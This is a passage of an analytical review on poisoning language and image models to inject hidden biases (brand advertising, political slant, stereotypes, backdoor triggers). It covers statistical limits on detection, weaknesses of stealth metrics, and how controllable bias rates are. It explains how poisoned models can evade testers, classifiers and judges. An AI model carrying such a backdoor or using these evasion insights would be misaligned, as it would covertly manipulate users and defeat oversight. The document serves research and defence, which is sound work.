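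The tester can save many outputs by quickly dropping pairs that look unbiased. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012) considers a bag of mostly ordinary coins and a few that land heads more often, from which a player has to find one of the biased coins with as few flips as possible. Coins correspond to triggers and flips to outputs.

Jamieson and colleagues studied versions of the puzzle in which the player doesn't know how many coins are biased or how strongly. If a fraction a of the coins is biased, a player who decides after each flip whether to continue with the same coin needs a number of flips roughly proportional to 1/a, while one who flips every coin the same small number of times needs a number proportional to 1/a². Choosing the best fixed number of flips per coin removes most, but not all, of that disadvantage.

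For the doctor's larger lift, a tester could drop a pair as soon as the likelihood ratio fell to one fifth, which would wrongly discard the real trigger at most a fifth of the time. A pair that isn't the trigger would take only about three pictures on average to rule out, but with 499,500 pairs the search would still need about 1.6 million pictures.

Spillover lets the tester search with far fewer pictures. For prompts with "doctor" but not "reading", the attack raised the share of dark-skinned people from 16.6 to 33.9 percent, so a tester could try the 1,000 words one at a time. At these rates, each word needs about 122 pictures after correction, or 122,000 in total, less than a tenth of the number needed to search the pairs. After finding "doctor", the tester could look for the word that makes the bias stronger. This works only if the attack spills over, as it did in Naseh and colleagues'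 experiments, where the average bias rate on prompts with just one of the two words rose in all six categories.

Testers can also avoid guessing the trigger by examining a large sample of ordinary requests, some of which may contain it, but this dilutes the bias. If one request in 100 contains the trigger, the old person's lift of 24.9 points becomes an average lift of 0.249 points, and the tester needs about 310,000 outputs to detect it. A tester who knew the trigger would need only about 3,000 requests to find 30 that contain it.

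An unknown baseline makes this approach even harder. Suppose the tester takes one output per request and finds the feature in 44.1 percent of the outputs. A few requests could have a high rate and the many others a lower one, or all could have the same rate, and no number of single outputs can distinguish these cases. The tester has to repeat requests and check whether the feature appears more often for some than for others. Jamieson and colleagues proved that when the rates are close together, a mixture that takes n samples to detect with known rates takes on the order of n² samples with unknown rates.

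### The square-root limit

So far, the tester has been looking for a lift of a given size. We can also start with n relevant outputs pooled from many users and work out how large a bias could go undetected in them.

Without an attack, the expected number of outputs with the feature is n × p₀. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(n × p₀ × (1 − p₀))

An attack with a lift of d adds n × d outputs on average. If the addition is to stay within one standard deviation, d can be at most

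d = √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

The permitted lift therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The number of extra biased outputs that can stay hidden is this lift times n, so it grows only in proportion to √n. For example, with four times as many outputs, an attack can hide twice as many extra biased ones.

The table uses the old person's baseline again. A tester who looks only for increases and accepts a 5 percent false alarm rate would detect one of this size about 26 percent of the time.

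| Outputs pooled | Extra biased outputs within one standard deviation | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 million | 496 | 0.05 |
| 100 million | 4,963 | 0.005 |

Individual users are much less able to detect the bias than someone with access to the pool. If one person receives 20 relevant pictures, the published attack adds about 5 old people to an expected 9, which is 2.2 standard deviations. A user who kept a careful tally might become suspicious, but few people keep one. If 50 such users combined their pictures, they would have 249 more old people than the expected 439, which is almost 16 standard deviations.

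This limit severely restricts an attack meant to influence many people. In the invented example earlier, a million users each made 10 relevant requests, and a lift of 30 percentage points produced 3 million extra biased outputs. With a baseline of 43.9 percent, only about 1,600 extra outputs would stay within one standard deviation. To stay hidden from someone who counted all 10 million outputs, the attacker would have to give up more than 99.9 percent of the extra biased outputs, so lowering the bias to a moderate rate would not be enough.

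The same square root limits how much information a sender can hide in a radio signal. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, considered a sender who transmits a weak signal over noisy channels to a receiver while a warden listens for it. They proved that in n uses of the channel, the sender can reliably send only on the order of √n bits without giving the warden a good chance of noticing. If the sender sends more, then as n grows, either the warden almost certainly detects the signal or the receiver can no longer read the message reliably.

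Their proof relies on two facts that also apply to biased outputs. Evidence adds up over independent observations, and a weak signal supplies evidence in proportion to the square of its strength. For a small lift d, the average evidence per output is approximately

D ≈ d² / (2 × p₀ × (1 − p₀))

Over n outputs the total is n × D, so to keep the total constant as n grows, d must shrink as 1/√n. (The approximation works well for the old person, where both formulas give 0.126, but not for the doctor, where the lift is too large and the approximation gives 1.32 instead of 0.93.) Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* that a square-root limit also holds for channels with a finite set of possible signals, which are closer to a count of features than radio noise is.

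Steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking files, has a similar law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports experiments with three real methods for hiding data in pictures and four methods for detecting it. The amount of data that could be hidden at a given risk of detection grew nearly in proportion to the square root of the picture's size.

Alice can choose a weaker signal if she knows that Willie will listen for longer, which gives her an advantage over a poisoned model. If the model's lift stays the same, every further output adds evidence, and a tester who collects enough outputs will detect any lift, however small.

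The square-root limit doesn't apply to perfectly secure steganography, which leaves the statistics of the file unchanged. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* notes that such a method could hide an amount of data proportional to the size of the file, though this is unlikely to be possible for complex media because nobody knows their statistics perfectly. An injected bias can't leave the statistics of its target feature unchanged, because the purpose of the attack is to change how often that feature appears.

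An attack can still leave an overall average unchanged if it makes the feature more common on some requests and less common on others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's patent experiment partly worked this way, since positive summaries became rarer when the trigger was absent. A tester who counted positive summaries across all documents could have missed an increase on documents with the trigger. Counting separately by topic guards against this but leaves a smaller sample for each topic.

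### Baselines, repeated prompts and pooling

Much of this arithmetic assumes that the tester knows the baseline rate exactly. If the tester has to measure that rate on a clean copy of the model, the old-person test needs about 61 outputs from each model instead of 30 from one. That is a modest amount of extra work, but the tester needs a copy they can trust, and the previous version of the model may contain the same poison.

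Errors in the baseline matter more as the sample grows. If a tester knows only that the clean rate is between 40 and 48 percent, an attack that raises it from 42 to 46 percent can stay hidden however many outputs the tester collects. Covert communication has an equivalent problem. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) notes that if the observer is uncertain about the noise level, the sender can keep sending at a constant rate and the square-root limit no longer applies.

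Testers are likely to be uncertain about the baseline in practice. Naseh and colleagues' clean model drew women in 14.7 percent of pictures for prompts with "professor" but not "cinematic", and in 8.6 percent for prompts with both words. A tester who took the baseline from the wrong set of prompts would be off by about 6 percentage points. The baseline can also change over time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users' prompts, the model itself and the documents it retrieves can all drift after release, and that each output may depend on earlier ones. A change in the count could therefore have a cause other than poisoning. Richter and colleagues' test lets the tester set a tolerance for small changes, but it also misses any attack that stays within that tolerance.

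Outputs that resemble one another provide less evidence than the formulas imply. Naseh and colleagues' 6,000 pictures per category came from 300 prompts with 20 pictures each. If pictures from the same prompt have a correlation of r, and there are m per prompt, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5, an invented value, the 6,000 pictures give about as much information as 570 independent ones. If repeating a prompt always produced the same result, they would give only as much as 300. A tester who wants to know how a model treats a topic in general should therefore use many different prompts instead of repeating one.

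Counting errors also weaken a test. Naseh and colleagues found that the software they used to count biased pictures agreed with human judgements on 97.6 percent of pictures for race, but only 90.4 percent for items such as the top hat. People and software both counted 73.4 percent of the item pictures as biased, so the errors in the two directions cancelled out, but they wouldn't at every bias rate. If the software mislabels 9.6 percent of pictures with the feature and 9.6 percent of those without it, the measured lift shrinks by about a fifth, and the tester needs about 50 percent more pictures.

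Finally, someone has to collect the outputs and count how often the bias appears. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could pool millions of answers, subject to its privacy rules, but it may have no reason to count mentions of a particular laptop brand. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, nobody has the combined answers. An outside tester can generate new answers from the same model, but has to choose the requests and may never include the trigger.

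## How do researchers measure whether a bias would go unnoticed?

A tester can calculate how many outputs are needed to detect a bias without asking people what they noticed, but showing that users would miss the bias requires evidence about people. Few papers on poisoning collect any. More often, researchers show that some score looks normal and conclude that the attack is stealthy. The strength of that evidence depends on whose attention the score is a proxy for.

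### Kinds of stealth

Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models and distinguished three qualities that researchers call stealth. An attack with high poison efficiency needs few poisoned examples, so the developer has fewer to find. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has the label a person would give it, so checking the labels reveals nothing wrong. Input and model stealthiness describe how well the poisoned texts or the finished model pass inspection. Efficiency appears in 28 of the papers, clean labels in 15, and input or model stealthiness in 39.

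For a set of n poisoned texts, Fendley and colleagues define input stealthiness as an average:

(s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)) / n

Here the function s scores how natural a text is, for example by its grammar or fluency. Model stealthiness is a score that a defender calculates from a model's behaviour or internal activity. It is close to 1 if the model looks clean.

None of these definitions includes a person who uses the finished model. Fendley and colleagues come closest when they say that an attack has low model stealthiness if it produces the same output for many different inputs. This resembles the worry about bias rates near 100 percent, but they have in mind a defender who deliberately compares outputs.

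An attack can count as stealthy even if its bias appears in most of the relevant answers. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) poisoned 25 of 10,000 training examples (0.25 percent). The model then advertised an invented company called Gibble in 69.4 percent of its summaries of product reviews. A smaller model trained on the first model's answers did so in 76.9 percent.

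Six kinds of measure are common in this literature, and each stands in for a different observer.

| Measure | What it examines | Observer it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the request | One output and its request | A user who checks that they got what they asked for |
| Scores on ordinary tasks | Answers to standard test questions | A developer who checks quality before release |
| Fluency or perplexity | The wording of a text | A filter that removes garbled training data |
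| Toxicity and bias classifiers | Offensive or prejudiced content | A content moderator |
| Language-model judge | An output, with instructions on what to look for | An auditor |
| Human rating | Texts or pictures, usually with a warning | An inspector who expects to find something |

None of the automatic measures involves watching people use the model in ordinary conditions. Nearly all of them also score each output separately and average the results, so they can't detect the repetition that would probably make people notice a bias that appears very often.

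### Scores that stay the same

Naseh and colleagues' main evidence of stealth is how well pictures match their prompts, measured with CLIPScore. They also use this kind of comparison to test whether their training data would get past automatic filters, which remove pictures whose captions don't fit. About 78 percent of the picture-caption pairs they generated passed a common filter of this kind. This is direct evidence about the filter, which only compares pictures with captions, but less direct evidence about users, who do much more than that.

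For language models, researchers usually check whether the poisoned model still does well on a standard test. Chaudhari and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and took 500 questions from five subjects, including college biology and electrical engineering. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the attack is stealthy and that exam scores are useless for detecting it.

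The second conclusion is much better supported. Biology exam questions don't involve summarizing product reviews, and a multiple-choice answer has no room for an advertisement. The score would therefore be the same whether Gibble appeared in 10 percent of the summaries or in all of them. An unchanged score shows only that a developer who checks nothing else would miss the attack.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, show that a model can become more biased while largely keeping the general abilities that ordinary tests measure. They trained models on stories and computer code written by a biased model, after removing every example that referred to the group in question. They then used a test that asks for judgements about people without giving enough information to make them. A score for stereotyped answers rose by an average of 25.2 points for a Llama model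 that learned from the stories, and by 16.4 for an OLMo model. These averages use the highest score that each model reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect.

Some of the outputs in that experiment look biased, even though the training texts look harmless. When Cho and colleagues asked for the typical career paths of people from different racial backgrounds, the original Llama model's answer was that careers depend on many factors. The altered model's answer made sweeping claims about which races do well in sport, science or business. Many readers would object to those claims on first reading.

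Some researchers measure stealth by checking whether the bias spreads to unrelated answers. Chaudhari and colleagues call one version of their attack stealthy because Gibble never appeared in the poisoned models' answers on other tasks. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tracks two rates during training: how often a model expresses an injected preference, such as one for Fanta, and how often that preference leaks into answers to general questions. The "stealth window" is the period when the model already expresses the preference at a substantial rate but the leakage rate is still near its baseline.

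A low leakage rate hides the bias from testers who send general questions and from users who never ask about soft drinks. It does not hide the bias from users who do ask, since they could get the same brand every time. In the exposure formula, leakage applies to requests without the trigger, while the argument about noticing a high bias rate applies to requests that contain it.

### Fluency and similarity

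Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Garbled text has a high perplexity, so a developer can filter it out by removing training examples above some limit.

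Chaudhari and colleagues found that their biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the clean examples in the training set, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would let them through. But they calculated perplexity with the same language model that wrote the biased responses, and a model assigns low perplexity to its own writing. The gap is also large enough that a developer who looked for unusually low perplexity might have found the poison.

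*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) directly tests such measures on attacks against text classifiers, in which the attacker adds a phrase to training texts or rewrites them in some style. Researchers often judge how subtle these changes are with automatic scores, including ParaScore, which rates how well the altered text paraphrases the original. You and Lowd compared these scores with the judgements of seven students, who picked out the reviews that seemed poisoned from a set of 200 poisoned and 200 clean film reviews.

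| Change to the review | ParaScore | Poisoned reviews that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase about a 3D movie inserted | 0.939 | 22.1% |
| Plain paraphrase by a language model | 0.913 | 93.6% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 0.911 | 37.9% |
| Imitation of a tweet | 0.884 | 54.3% |
| Biblical style | 0.883 | 36.4% |

ParaScore was highest for the change that people spotted most easily. The inserted phrase leaves the other words unchanged, so the text stays very similar to the original, but a sentence about a 3D movie looks absurd in the middle of an unrelated remark. The plain paraphrase and the unusual sentence structure had almost the same ParaScore, yet people missed one about two and a half times as often as the other.

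You and Lowd tested ten attacks. Calculated from their published figures, the correlation between ParaScore and the share of poisoned reviews that people missed is about −0.1, so ParaScore didn't predict what people would notice. A second similarity measure did worse, at about −0.3. Perplexity did better, at about 0.5 in the expected direction, though ten attacks are too few to establish that it works. You and Lowd conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on automatic scores alone to decide whether a poisoned text is stealthy.

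These results concern training texts, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the outputs of a model with an injected bias. There is little reason to expect automatic scores to do better there, because a reader would object to a fluent advertisement in a fluent answer for reasons other than its wording.

### Toxicity and bias classifiers

Chaudhari and colleagues also ran three existing detectors on their biased training examples. A toxicity classifier gave both the biased and the clean responses a score of zero. Honest, a measure of hurtful sentence completions, gave 0.008 for the biased responses and 0.006 for the clean ones. These detectors look for hate and insults, and an advertisement for Gibble contains neither, so the low scores are unsurprising. A simple search for the word "Gibble", which the researchers used to calculate most of the bias rate, would have found the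 advertisement.

The other detector, Regard, measures how positively a text portrays people. It classified 61.4 percent of the clean responses as negative and 3.1 percent as positive, compared with 32.9 and 19.0 percent of the biased ones. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign of stealth, because the biased responses look more neutral. A moderator who looks only for negative portrayals would miss the bias, but a tester who had clean responses for comparison would notice the shift toward positive ones.

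A toxicity classifier should be more likely to catch an injected bias that is itself a prejudice. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) poisoned models to give stereotyped replies to requests written in African American Vernacular English. They scored the replies with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, and asked GPT-4o to check them for ten stereotypes about Black people.

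In one experiment, Abbas and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 3,800 clean examples and four poisoned ones. Its average toxicity score for requests in the dialect was 0.75, slightly below the unpoisoned model's 0.95, but GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34 percent of the replies. They conclude that toxicity scores detect offensive words but miss stereotypes in polite language.

That is very plausible, since a reply can be condescending without containing a rude word. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the stereotyping the poison caused, because Abbas and colleagues report no GPT-4o results for the unpoisoned models. With 200 poisoned examples instead of four, the share of stereotyped replies from the Qwen model was 42 percent, not much higher. If GPT-4o would also have flagged about 30 percent of the clean model's replies, the four examples had almost no effect, and there was almost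 nothing for the toxicity score to detect.

GPT-4o may well flag some harmless replies, because its instructions list the ten stereotypes and ask how biased the reply is toward Black individuals, which encourages it to find bias. Toxicity scores also rose with heavier poisoning. In a larger Llama model with 200 poisoned examples, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 72 percent of replies, and the toxicity score rose from 5.3 to 35.1. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that a reply is free of prejudice, and no evidence about whether it favors a brand.

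### Judges that know what to look for

A language-model judge can be instructed to look for almost any bias, but its performance depends heavily on whether the instructions describe the right one. Chaudhari and colleagues asked a judge to rate training examples for bias in general, from 1 to 10, without mentioning advertisements. The poisoned examples got low ratings, similar to those of clean examples from other tasks. But the researchers had repeatedly revised the poisoned examples to get low ratings from a smaller judge in the same family of models, so low ratings from the larger one aren't surprising. They accept that a judge instructed to look for the particular bias could find it.

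To measure the bias rate, researchers tell the judge what to look for. Naseh and colleagues counted biased pictures using a vision model called LLaVA, which answered questions such as "Do you see a top hat?" In their check of 500 images, LLaVA agreed with people on 97.6 percent of the pictures for race and 90.4 percent for the top hat.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two judges who each said yes to 73.4 percent of the top hat pictures at random would agree 61 percent of the time. The actual agreement rate is about three quarters of the way from 61 to 100 percent. For race, people saw the target feature in 89.0 percent of the pictures and LLaVA saw it in 87.4 percent, so LLaVA slightly undercounted the bias.

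The comparison is good evidence that LLaVA counts the bias accurately, but not that the bias is invisible. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since people who looked for a top hat had little trouble seeing one. Ordinary users, who haven't been asked to look for a hat, might see it and think nothing of it.

For text, a judge often has to give a score instead of a yes or no, and the researchers then have to decide which scores count. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attack in which a user implants false claims by rating a chatbot's answers. They gave GPT-4o a list of the claims and had it score each answer from 0 to 1 in two ways: for repeating a claim, and for subtler influence, such as unfounded suspicion of the subject. They combined the two as

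0.7 × explicit score + 0.3 × subtle score

An answer counted as poisoned if the result was at least 0.4. Answers from 0.25 up to 0.4 were called "subtle influence" and did not count towards the attack's success.

With these weights, an answer that is slanted throughout but never repeats a claim scores at most 0.3, so it never counts as poisoned. This could change the reported rate a lot. In the following invented example, a model gives 100 answers of four kinds.

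| Kind of answer | Number | Explicit score | Subtle score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false claim | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Presents the claim as a possibility | 15 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.54 |
| Adopts only the suspicious tone | 25 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Shows no influence | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the same model and the same answers, a cut-off of 0.4 gives a bias rate of 35 percent. The rate would be 20 percent with a cut-off of 0.6, which Hillel and colleagues use for "confirmed" cases, and 60 percent with a cut-off of 0.25. The 25 answers that change the rate most are also the ones a user would be least likely to notice, so the 0.4 cut-off leaves out the best-hidden part of the bias.

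A lower cut-off would also flag more answers from a clean model that merely sound sceptical, so it isn't automatically better. To account for this, researchers can apply several cut-offs to both the clean and the poisoned model and report the lift at each one.

Hillel and colleagues checked their judge by reading most of its decisions in a first round of experiments, correcting its instructions where it went wrong, and spot-checking later decisions. All the final decisions they reviewed matched human judgement. As with LLaVA, this validates the counting, and the checkers knew what the false claims were.

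The form of the question can matter even more than the cut-off. When a model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the attack raised the share of false choices from 5 to 65 percent. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions such as "What is a Wag?", models trained on similar mixtures generally gave their original answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16 percent of the open answers were. Ordinary users mostly ask open questions, so a rate from a multiple-choice test could greatly overstate how often they would have a chance to notice the bias.

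### Human inspectors

Experiments with people avoid many of these problems, but the people usually know they are looking for something. The students in You and Lowd's experiment first rated other qualities of the poisoned reviews, partly so that they would learn what such texts were like, and then practised on examples with explanations. Half of the reviews on every page were poisoned. This is a sensible way to study annotators who clean training data, but chatbot users get no training and have no reason to think that half of the answers are suspect.

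*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports a similar test, in which 34 students saw five texts at a time and tried to pick the one with a trigger. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. For one attack, the students were right 97.1 percent of the time, but only 44.1 percent after the researchers reworded the trigger to sound more natural. After similar rewording for another attack, 8 of the 34 students (23.5 percent) were right, about the same as guessing.

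Because everyone has to choose one of the five texts, a suspicious person can't do better by flagging everything. But the texts were inputs to the model, so the experiment applies to someone who reads other people's requests, such as a developer going through logs. A user who has just typed a question about laptops won't find the word "laptop" suspicious, regardless of the test results.

Inspectors' results are still useful for judging what users might notice. If people who know what to look for can't find a bias, ordinary users are unlikely to find it either. But a bias that inspectors find easily could still go unnoticed in ordinary use.

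### A test of casual notice

To find out whether the bias rate affects how likely people are to notice the bias when they aren't looking for it, researchers would have to vary the rate and keep everything else the same. They could recruit people under a different stated purpose, as Tang and colleagues did when they told participants that the study was about a chatbot's personality. They would then randomly assign each person to a clean model or to one with a bias rate of, for example, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a product more may also differ in how closely they read.

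The simplest way to produce these rates is to prepare a clean and a biased answer to every request and mix them in the right proportions. All groups then see biased outputs of the same intensity. This works well for pictures or for tasks that are the same for everyone. In free conversation, researchers would need a live model and should record how many biased outputs each person received, since someone assigned to a 50 percent rate could easily see three biased answers out of four.

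The length of the experiment should match real use, since people may not connect answers they received months apart. Researchers could give some participants all the relevant requests in one session and spread them over several weeks for others, with unrelated requests in between. People notice a slant more readily when they disagree with it, so researchers should also ask about political views or favourite brands beforehand, in a longer questionnaire that doesn't reveal the subject of the study.

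Afterwards, researchers should ask questions that start open and become more specific. They might first ask whether anything about the answers stood out, then whether the assistant seemed to favour anything, then whether it favoured a particular brand, and finally whether the participant thinks someone arranged this. Participants shouldn't be able to go back and change earlier replies. Only the first question comes close to measuring whether people notice the bias without being prompted. The later ones show how many people saw the brand but didn't find it worth mentioning, and how many of those who found it odd suspected tampering. Whoever classifies the replies shouldn't know which group they came from.

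Researchers can also record behavior that suggests participants noticed the bias, such as complaining, repeating a request, asking the assistant about its motives or no longer using it. If they also measured changes in opinion or choice, the same experiment would show how much each bias rate influences people and how many of them notice it. Epstein and Robertson measured both in their search experiments, but for only a few arrangements of results.

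Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 20 percent of people using the clean model report a slant and 30 percent of people using a biased model do. The researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing four bias rates against one clean group would therefore take about 1,450 people.

### Counting false alarms

The group with the clean model is essential because some people will report a slant that isn't there. Even a chatbot with no injected bias mentions brands and disagrees with some users. If 60 percent of people with the biased model say it favoured a brand, that means little until we know what percentage of people with the clean model say the same.

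Psychologists who study detection call a correct report a hit and a mistaken one a false alarm, and combine the two rates into a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.5) is 0, and shares under a half give negative values. For a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent,

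d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

The formula assumes that people's levels of suspicion at the end of the session follow a bell curve, and that people report a bias if their suspicion exceeds some threshold. The biased model shifts the curve upwards, and d′ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the biased model made people no more suspicious than the clean one.

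How suspicious people must be before they report a bias depends heavily on the question they are asked. In an invented example where the bias is equally noticeable each time, an open question draws reports only from very suspicious people, while a leading question draws them from almost anyone.

| Question | False alarms | Hits | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did anything stand out?" | 2% | 17% | 1.1 |
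| "Did the assistant favour anything?" | 20% | 60% | 1.1 |
| "Did it push a brand on you?" | 50% | 86% | 1.1 |

A paper could therefore accurately report that 17 percent of users noticed the bias or that 86 percent did. In a real experiment, d′ might also change from one question to the next, because a pointed question can remind people of things they had seen and forgotten.

Researchers can't calculate d′ without a clean group. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 30 percent of the people whose view the writing assistant contradicted disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. If 10 percent would have said this about a fair assistant, d′ would be about 0.8. If 30 percent would have, d′ would be 0, and the figure would not be evidence that anyone noticed the slant.

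The measure d′ was designed for one person making many judgements. Here each person makes only one, so d′ describes the group as a whole and doesn't distinguish a few very alert people from many slightly uneasy ones. It is also imprecise in small samples. With 30 people in each group, hit and false-alarm rates of 60 and 20 percent would give a 95 percent confidence interval for d′ of roughly 0.4 to 1.8. If nobody in a group reports anything, z is infinite, and researchers have to make a small correction to the counts.

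Researchers could test the argument for a moderate bias rate by measuring d′ at each rate. If people notice a bias mainly because it has no exceptions, d′ should stay low up to about 75 percent and then rise sharply toward 100. If every biased output adds to suspicion, d′ should rise steadily from the lowest rate, and an attacker who lowered the rate would lose exposures roughly in proportion to the concealment gained.

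## Can the bias rate be set and held?

An attacker who poisons training data can't set the bias rate directly, whereas researchers running an experiment with people can choose the proportion of biased answers to show. The rate results from training, and other people control much of what determines it, such as the developer who trains the model and the users who decide what to ask. The argument for an intermediate rate, high enough to influence people but low enough to escape notice, assumes that the attacker has more control than this.

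### Some requests resist a slant

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca, a small chatbot, to treat every request about a chosen topic as if it came with a hidden instruction to be subtly negative. The poisoned examples paired requests with answers generated using that instruction, but left out the instruction itself. Another language model rated the sentiment of Alpaca's answers to 200 test requests per topic.

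The table shows the share of negative answers. The last column is for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that wrote the answers in the poisoned examples. In this test, it received the instruction explicitly.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | Lift (points) | OpenAI model with open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.5 | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 66.0 | 76.5% |
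| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 22.0 | 34.0% |

The poison fraction was the same each time, but the lift ranged from 22 to 66 points. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion is harder to slant because the pre-training text already contained much debate about it, while OpenAI was a fairly new subject.

Adding more poisoned examples raised the bias rate only up to a point. Yan and colleagues attribute this plateau to the requests. Some ask for a fact, such as which president Biden served under as vice president, and others ask for something positive, such as a list of Biden's achievements. A negative answer to either kind would be visibly bad.

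The last column suggests another reason. Even with an open instruction, the OpenAI model was negative about Biden in only 44 percent of its answers. If it was about as negative when it wrote the poisoned examples, more than half of them were not negative, and Alpaca may have reproduced that proportion. Under either explanation, nobody chose 44.5 percent as a target.

The slant also made the answers worse. GPT-4 rated their quality from 1 to 10, and poisoning lowered the average from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. OpenAI, the topic whose bias rate rose the most, also lost the most quality, though three topics are too few to show a pattern. Users might not notice the loss. When Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

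A model may already show the bias at or above the intended rate before any poisoning. Clean Alpaca was positive about Biden in 82.5 percent of its answers, and an attack meant to make it more positive raised the share to 93.0 percent.

If a model gives biased answers to some kinds of request much less often than to others, the average rate is a poor predictor of what a particular user will see. Suppose half of the requests about a politician are for an assessment and get a negative answer 85 percent of the time, while the other half are for facts and get a negative answer 4 percent of the time. The average is 44.5 percent. A user who requests three assessments has a 61 percent chance of getting three negative answers, compared with 9 percent if every request had the average rate.

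The advertising attack by Chaudhari and colleagues shows the same problem in an extreme form. In their main experiments, the models always chose the most probable next word, so the same request always produced the same answer. A bias rate of 69.4 percent therefore means about 69 percent of the product reviews always led to an advertisement and the rest never did.

### The same attack on different models

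In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested how much the outcome varies between models. Their attack makes a model mention something the attacker has chosen, such as a year, an animal or a country, whenever it does a certain task. They tried 16 variants of the attack on each of 12 freely downloadable models, and the task was to write a poem from a title. They poisoned about 1 percent of the training examples.

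On average, the poisoned models mentioned the chosen item in 38.8 percent of their poems. A careful attacker might want a moderate rate like this, but the average combines very different results. Averages for individual models ranged from 25.9 to 52.2 percent. With the variant that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 percent, and the highest reached 91.5 percent. The overall averages for two other writing tasks were lower, at 22.0 and 12.3 percent.

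The lifts are probably somewhat smaller than these bias rates, because one of the chosen words was "birds", which an untouched model would presumably use in some poems anyway.

Model size didn't help predict the rate. The training method mattered much more, and an attacker who only supplies data doesn't choose it. In a comparison on three of the models, the average rate was 4.7 percent when Sun and colleagues adjusted all of a model's internal numbers. It was 43.1 percent when they used LoRA, a method that needs less computing power and trains a small add-on while leaving the original numbers unchanged.

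Sun and colleagues think that full training spreads the influence of the poisoned examples too thinly. They also made each adjustment ten times smaller in full training, which may explain part of the gap. Other studies don't show the same pattern. For Biden, Yan and colleagues got a rate of 44.5 percent with full training and 33.0 percent with LoRA. Chaudhari and colleagues got rates between 46.8 and 82.8 percent with full training. Even an attacker who knew which method a developer would use couldn't tell whether to expect a higher or lower rate.

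Sun and colleagues also tried to forecast the rate from the design of the attack and the size of the model. They trained a program to predict whether an attack's rate would be below 20 percent, from 20 to 50 percent, or above 50 percent. It was right 71.2 percent of the time for a new model on the poem task. On the other two tasks, it was right only 47.9 and 37.8 percent of the time, mostly because it predicted rates that were too high.

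Accuracy on those tasks rose to 74.7 and 82.6 percent when the program was also given the average length of the requests. Long requests tend to leave the model less room for an unrelated item. But the three tasks provided only three average lengths, and a fourth task didn't quite fit the pattern. Its requests averaged 126 words and its bias rate was 17.1 percent, higher than the 12.3 percent for a task with 56-word requests. Even a correct forecast of the middle group only places the bias rate within a range of 30 percentage points.

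Some of the variation is due to chance. Sun and colleagues repeated the poem experiments on three models with different random samples of training examples. The rate typically moved by about 5 points, but in one case, where a Gemma model was meant to mention a particular person, the rate averaged 63.7 percent with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The same attack could easily produce 50 percent in one run and 80 percent in another.

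### The middle of the range is the least predictable

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found that the bias rate rose steeply with the number of poisoned examples. This makes it harder for an attacker to aim for a middle rate than if the rise were slow and steady. The experiments used a small Qwen model trained to label incoming messages as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chatbot. The poisoned examples taught it to label any message as harmless if it began with a certain phrase.

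Adding nine poisoned examples to a training set of about 560 raised the attack's average success rate from 31 to 94 percent. Lelle trained three models for each number of poisoned examples tested, changing only the random choices, such as which messages to poison. The standard deviation of the three models' success rates reached 22 points near the middle of the rise, compared with 2 to 6 points near the top. The average once fell from 79 to 69 percent after Lelle added another poisoned example.

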